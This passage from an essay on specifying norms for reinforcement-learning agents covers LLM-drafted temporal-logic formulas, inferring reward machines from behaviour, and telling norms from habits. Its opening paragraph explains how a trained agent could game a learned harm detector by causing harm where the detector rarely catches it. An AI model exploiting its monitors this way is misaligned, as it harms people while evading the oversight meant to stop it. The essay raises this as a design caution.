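A learned detector might cover many of these cases, but training can teach the agent to exploit the detector's errors. Suppose a harm detector catches 80% of cases in one part of the map and none in another. A 40-point penalty then averages 32 points per harm in the first part and 0 in the second, so a reward-maximising agent has a reason to cause harm in the second. Error rates measured on random test cases understate this problem, because a trained agent doesn't choose its actions at random.

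### Formulas drafted by language models

A language model can draft a temporal-logic formula from an English rule, so the designer doesn't have to write the notation. But the formula can be well-formed and still have the wrong meaning. For example, a draft of "no selling until you have a licence" might use the until operator where release is needed, and a designer who can't read the notation would miss the mistake.

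Software can help with the check. Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent if no trace satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ or ψ ∧ ¬φ, and standard automata tools either confirm this or return a trace on which the two differ. A designer could ask for several drafts, compare them with these tools, and judge the traces on which they differ instead of reading the formulas. For example, the designer might decide whether a merchant who stays at home all year and never applies for a licence has broken the rule. This method finds disagreements between drafts but not a mistake they all share.

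Norms are probably harder to translate than task instructions, because legal and moral texts leave more to interpretation. "Return borrowed tools promptly" can't be written as a formula until somebody decides what "promptly" means. A language model may write "within ten steps", and the formula then includes a choice that neither the lawmaker nor the designer made. Comparing the formula with a reference wouldn't reveal this, since whoever wrote the reference had to make such a choice too.

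### Inferring a machine from conduct

When rules are hard to write down, one might hope to recover them from agents that already follow them. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer both the labelling function and the machine's transitions without seeing any rewards, labels or machine states. Their program takes as input a model of the environment, an upper limit on the number of machine states, and the agent's policy, given as the probability of each action after each history of environment states.

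The inference rests on one observation. If an agent on the same square behaves differently after two different histories, its machine must be in different states:

if π(a | s, τ) ≠ π(a | s, τ′) for some s and a, then τ and τ′ lead to different machine states

Here τ and τ′ are the two histories. The program collects such pairs, and a solver searches for labels and transitions that separate the two histories in every pair. With |S| environment states and at most u machine states, histories longer than |S| · u² steps rule out no further solutions. For 16 squares and four machine states, that limit is 256 steps.

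In the experiments on 4 × 4 grids, one robot carried goods from a pickup point to a drop-off point while avoiding four danger squares, and another patrolled four rooms in order. Histories of nine steps were enough for the program to recover the correct grouping of squares and the correct transitions for both tasks, apart from the names. The patrol task produced about 414 million pairs, which took up nearly 25 GB. A second version of the program, which queries only pairs on which the remaining candidate machines are evenly split, needed 0.15 GB and half the time.

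The missing names matter for norms, because the program's output showed that the delivery robot treated four squares alike, but not that the squares were dangerous, let alone forbidden. The method also requires exact action probabilities from an agent that is optimal for its rewards plus a bonus for randomness. Shehab and colleagues describe their work as a foundation and leave estimation from a limited number of observed runs to future work. Learning from human conduct would be much harder, since people are neither optimal nor consistent.

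### The obligatory and the usual

Shehab and colleagues note that several reward machines can make the same policy optimal, so even perfect knowledge of the policy is not enough to identify the rewards. For example, the merchant's original machine deducts 40 points for felling a tree, while the version produced by reward shaping adds 50. Both have the same optimal policy, so watching the merchant could not show whether felling earns him a penalty or a bonus.

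Conduct alone doesn't distinguish a norm from a habit either. Suppose every merchant in town keeps off a certain square. The square may be forbidden, the bandits there may be too strong, or there may be nothing on it worth having. A program that infers a prohibition from this pattern would be right only in the first case. It would make the opposite mistake with drivers who regularly exceed the speed limit, by inferring that speeding is allowed.

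Other kinds of norm are even less visible in behavior. If nobody in a town keeps a bobcat, the residents' conduct doesn't show whether keeping one is permitted. Agents that always comply never show what they would do after a breach, so the data may contain no evidence of a contrary-to-duty obligation. Because an inferred reward machine has a memory, Scheutz and Little's objection to learning norms from demonstrators doesn't apply to it, but these gaps in the data remain.

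People's reactions to deviations are better evidence. They may criticise or fine a driver who runs a red light, and the driver may apologise, whereas somebody who eats lunch an hour late at most surprises them. To use this evidence, a program would need labels for criticism, fines and apologies, which need their own counts-as rules.
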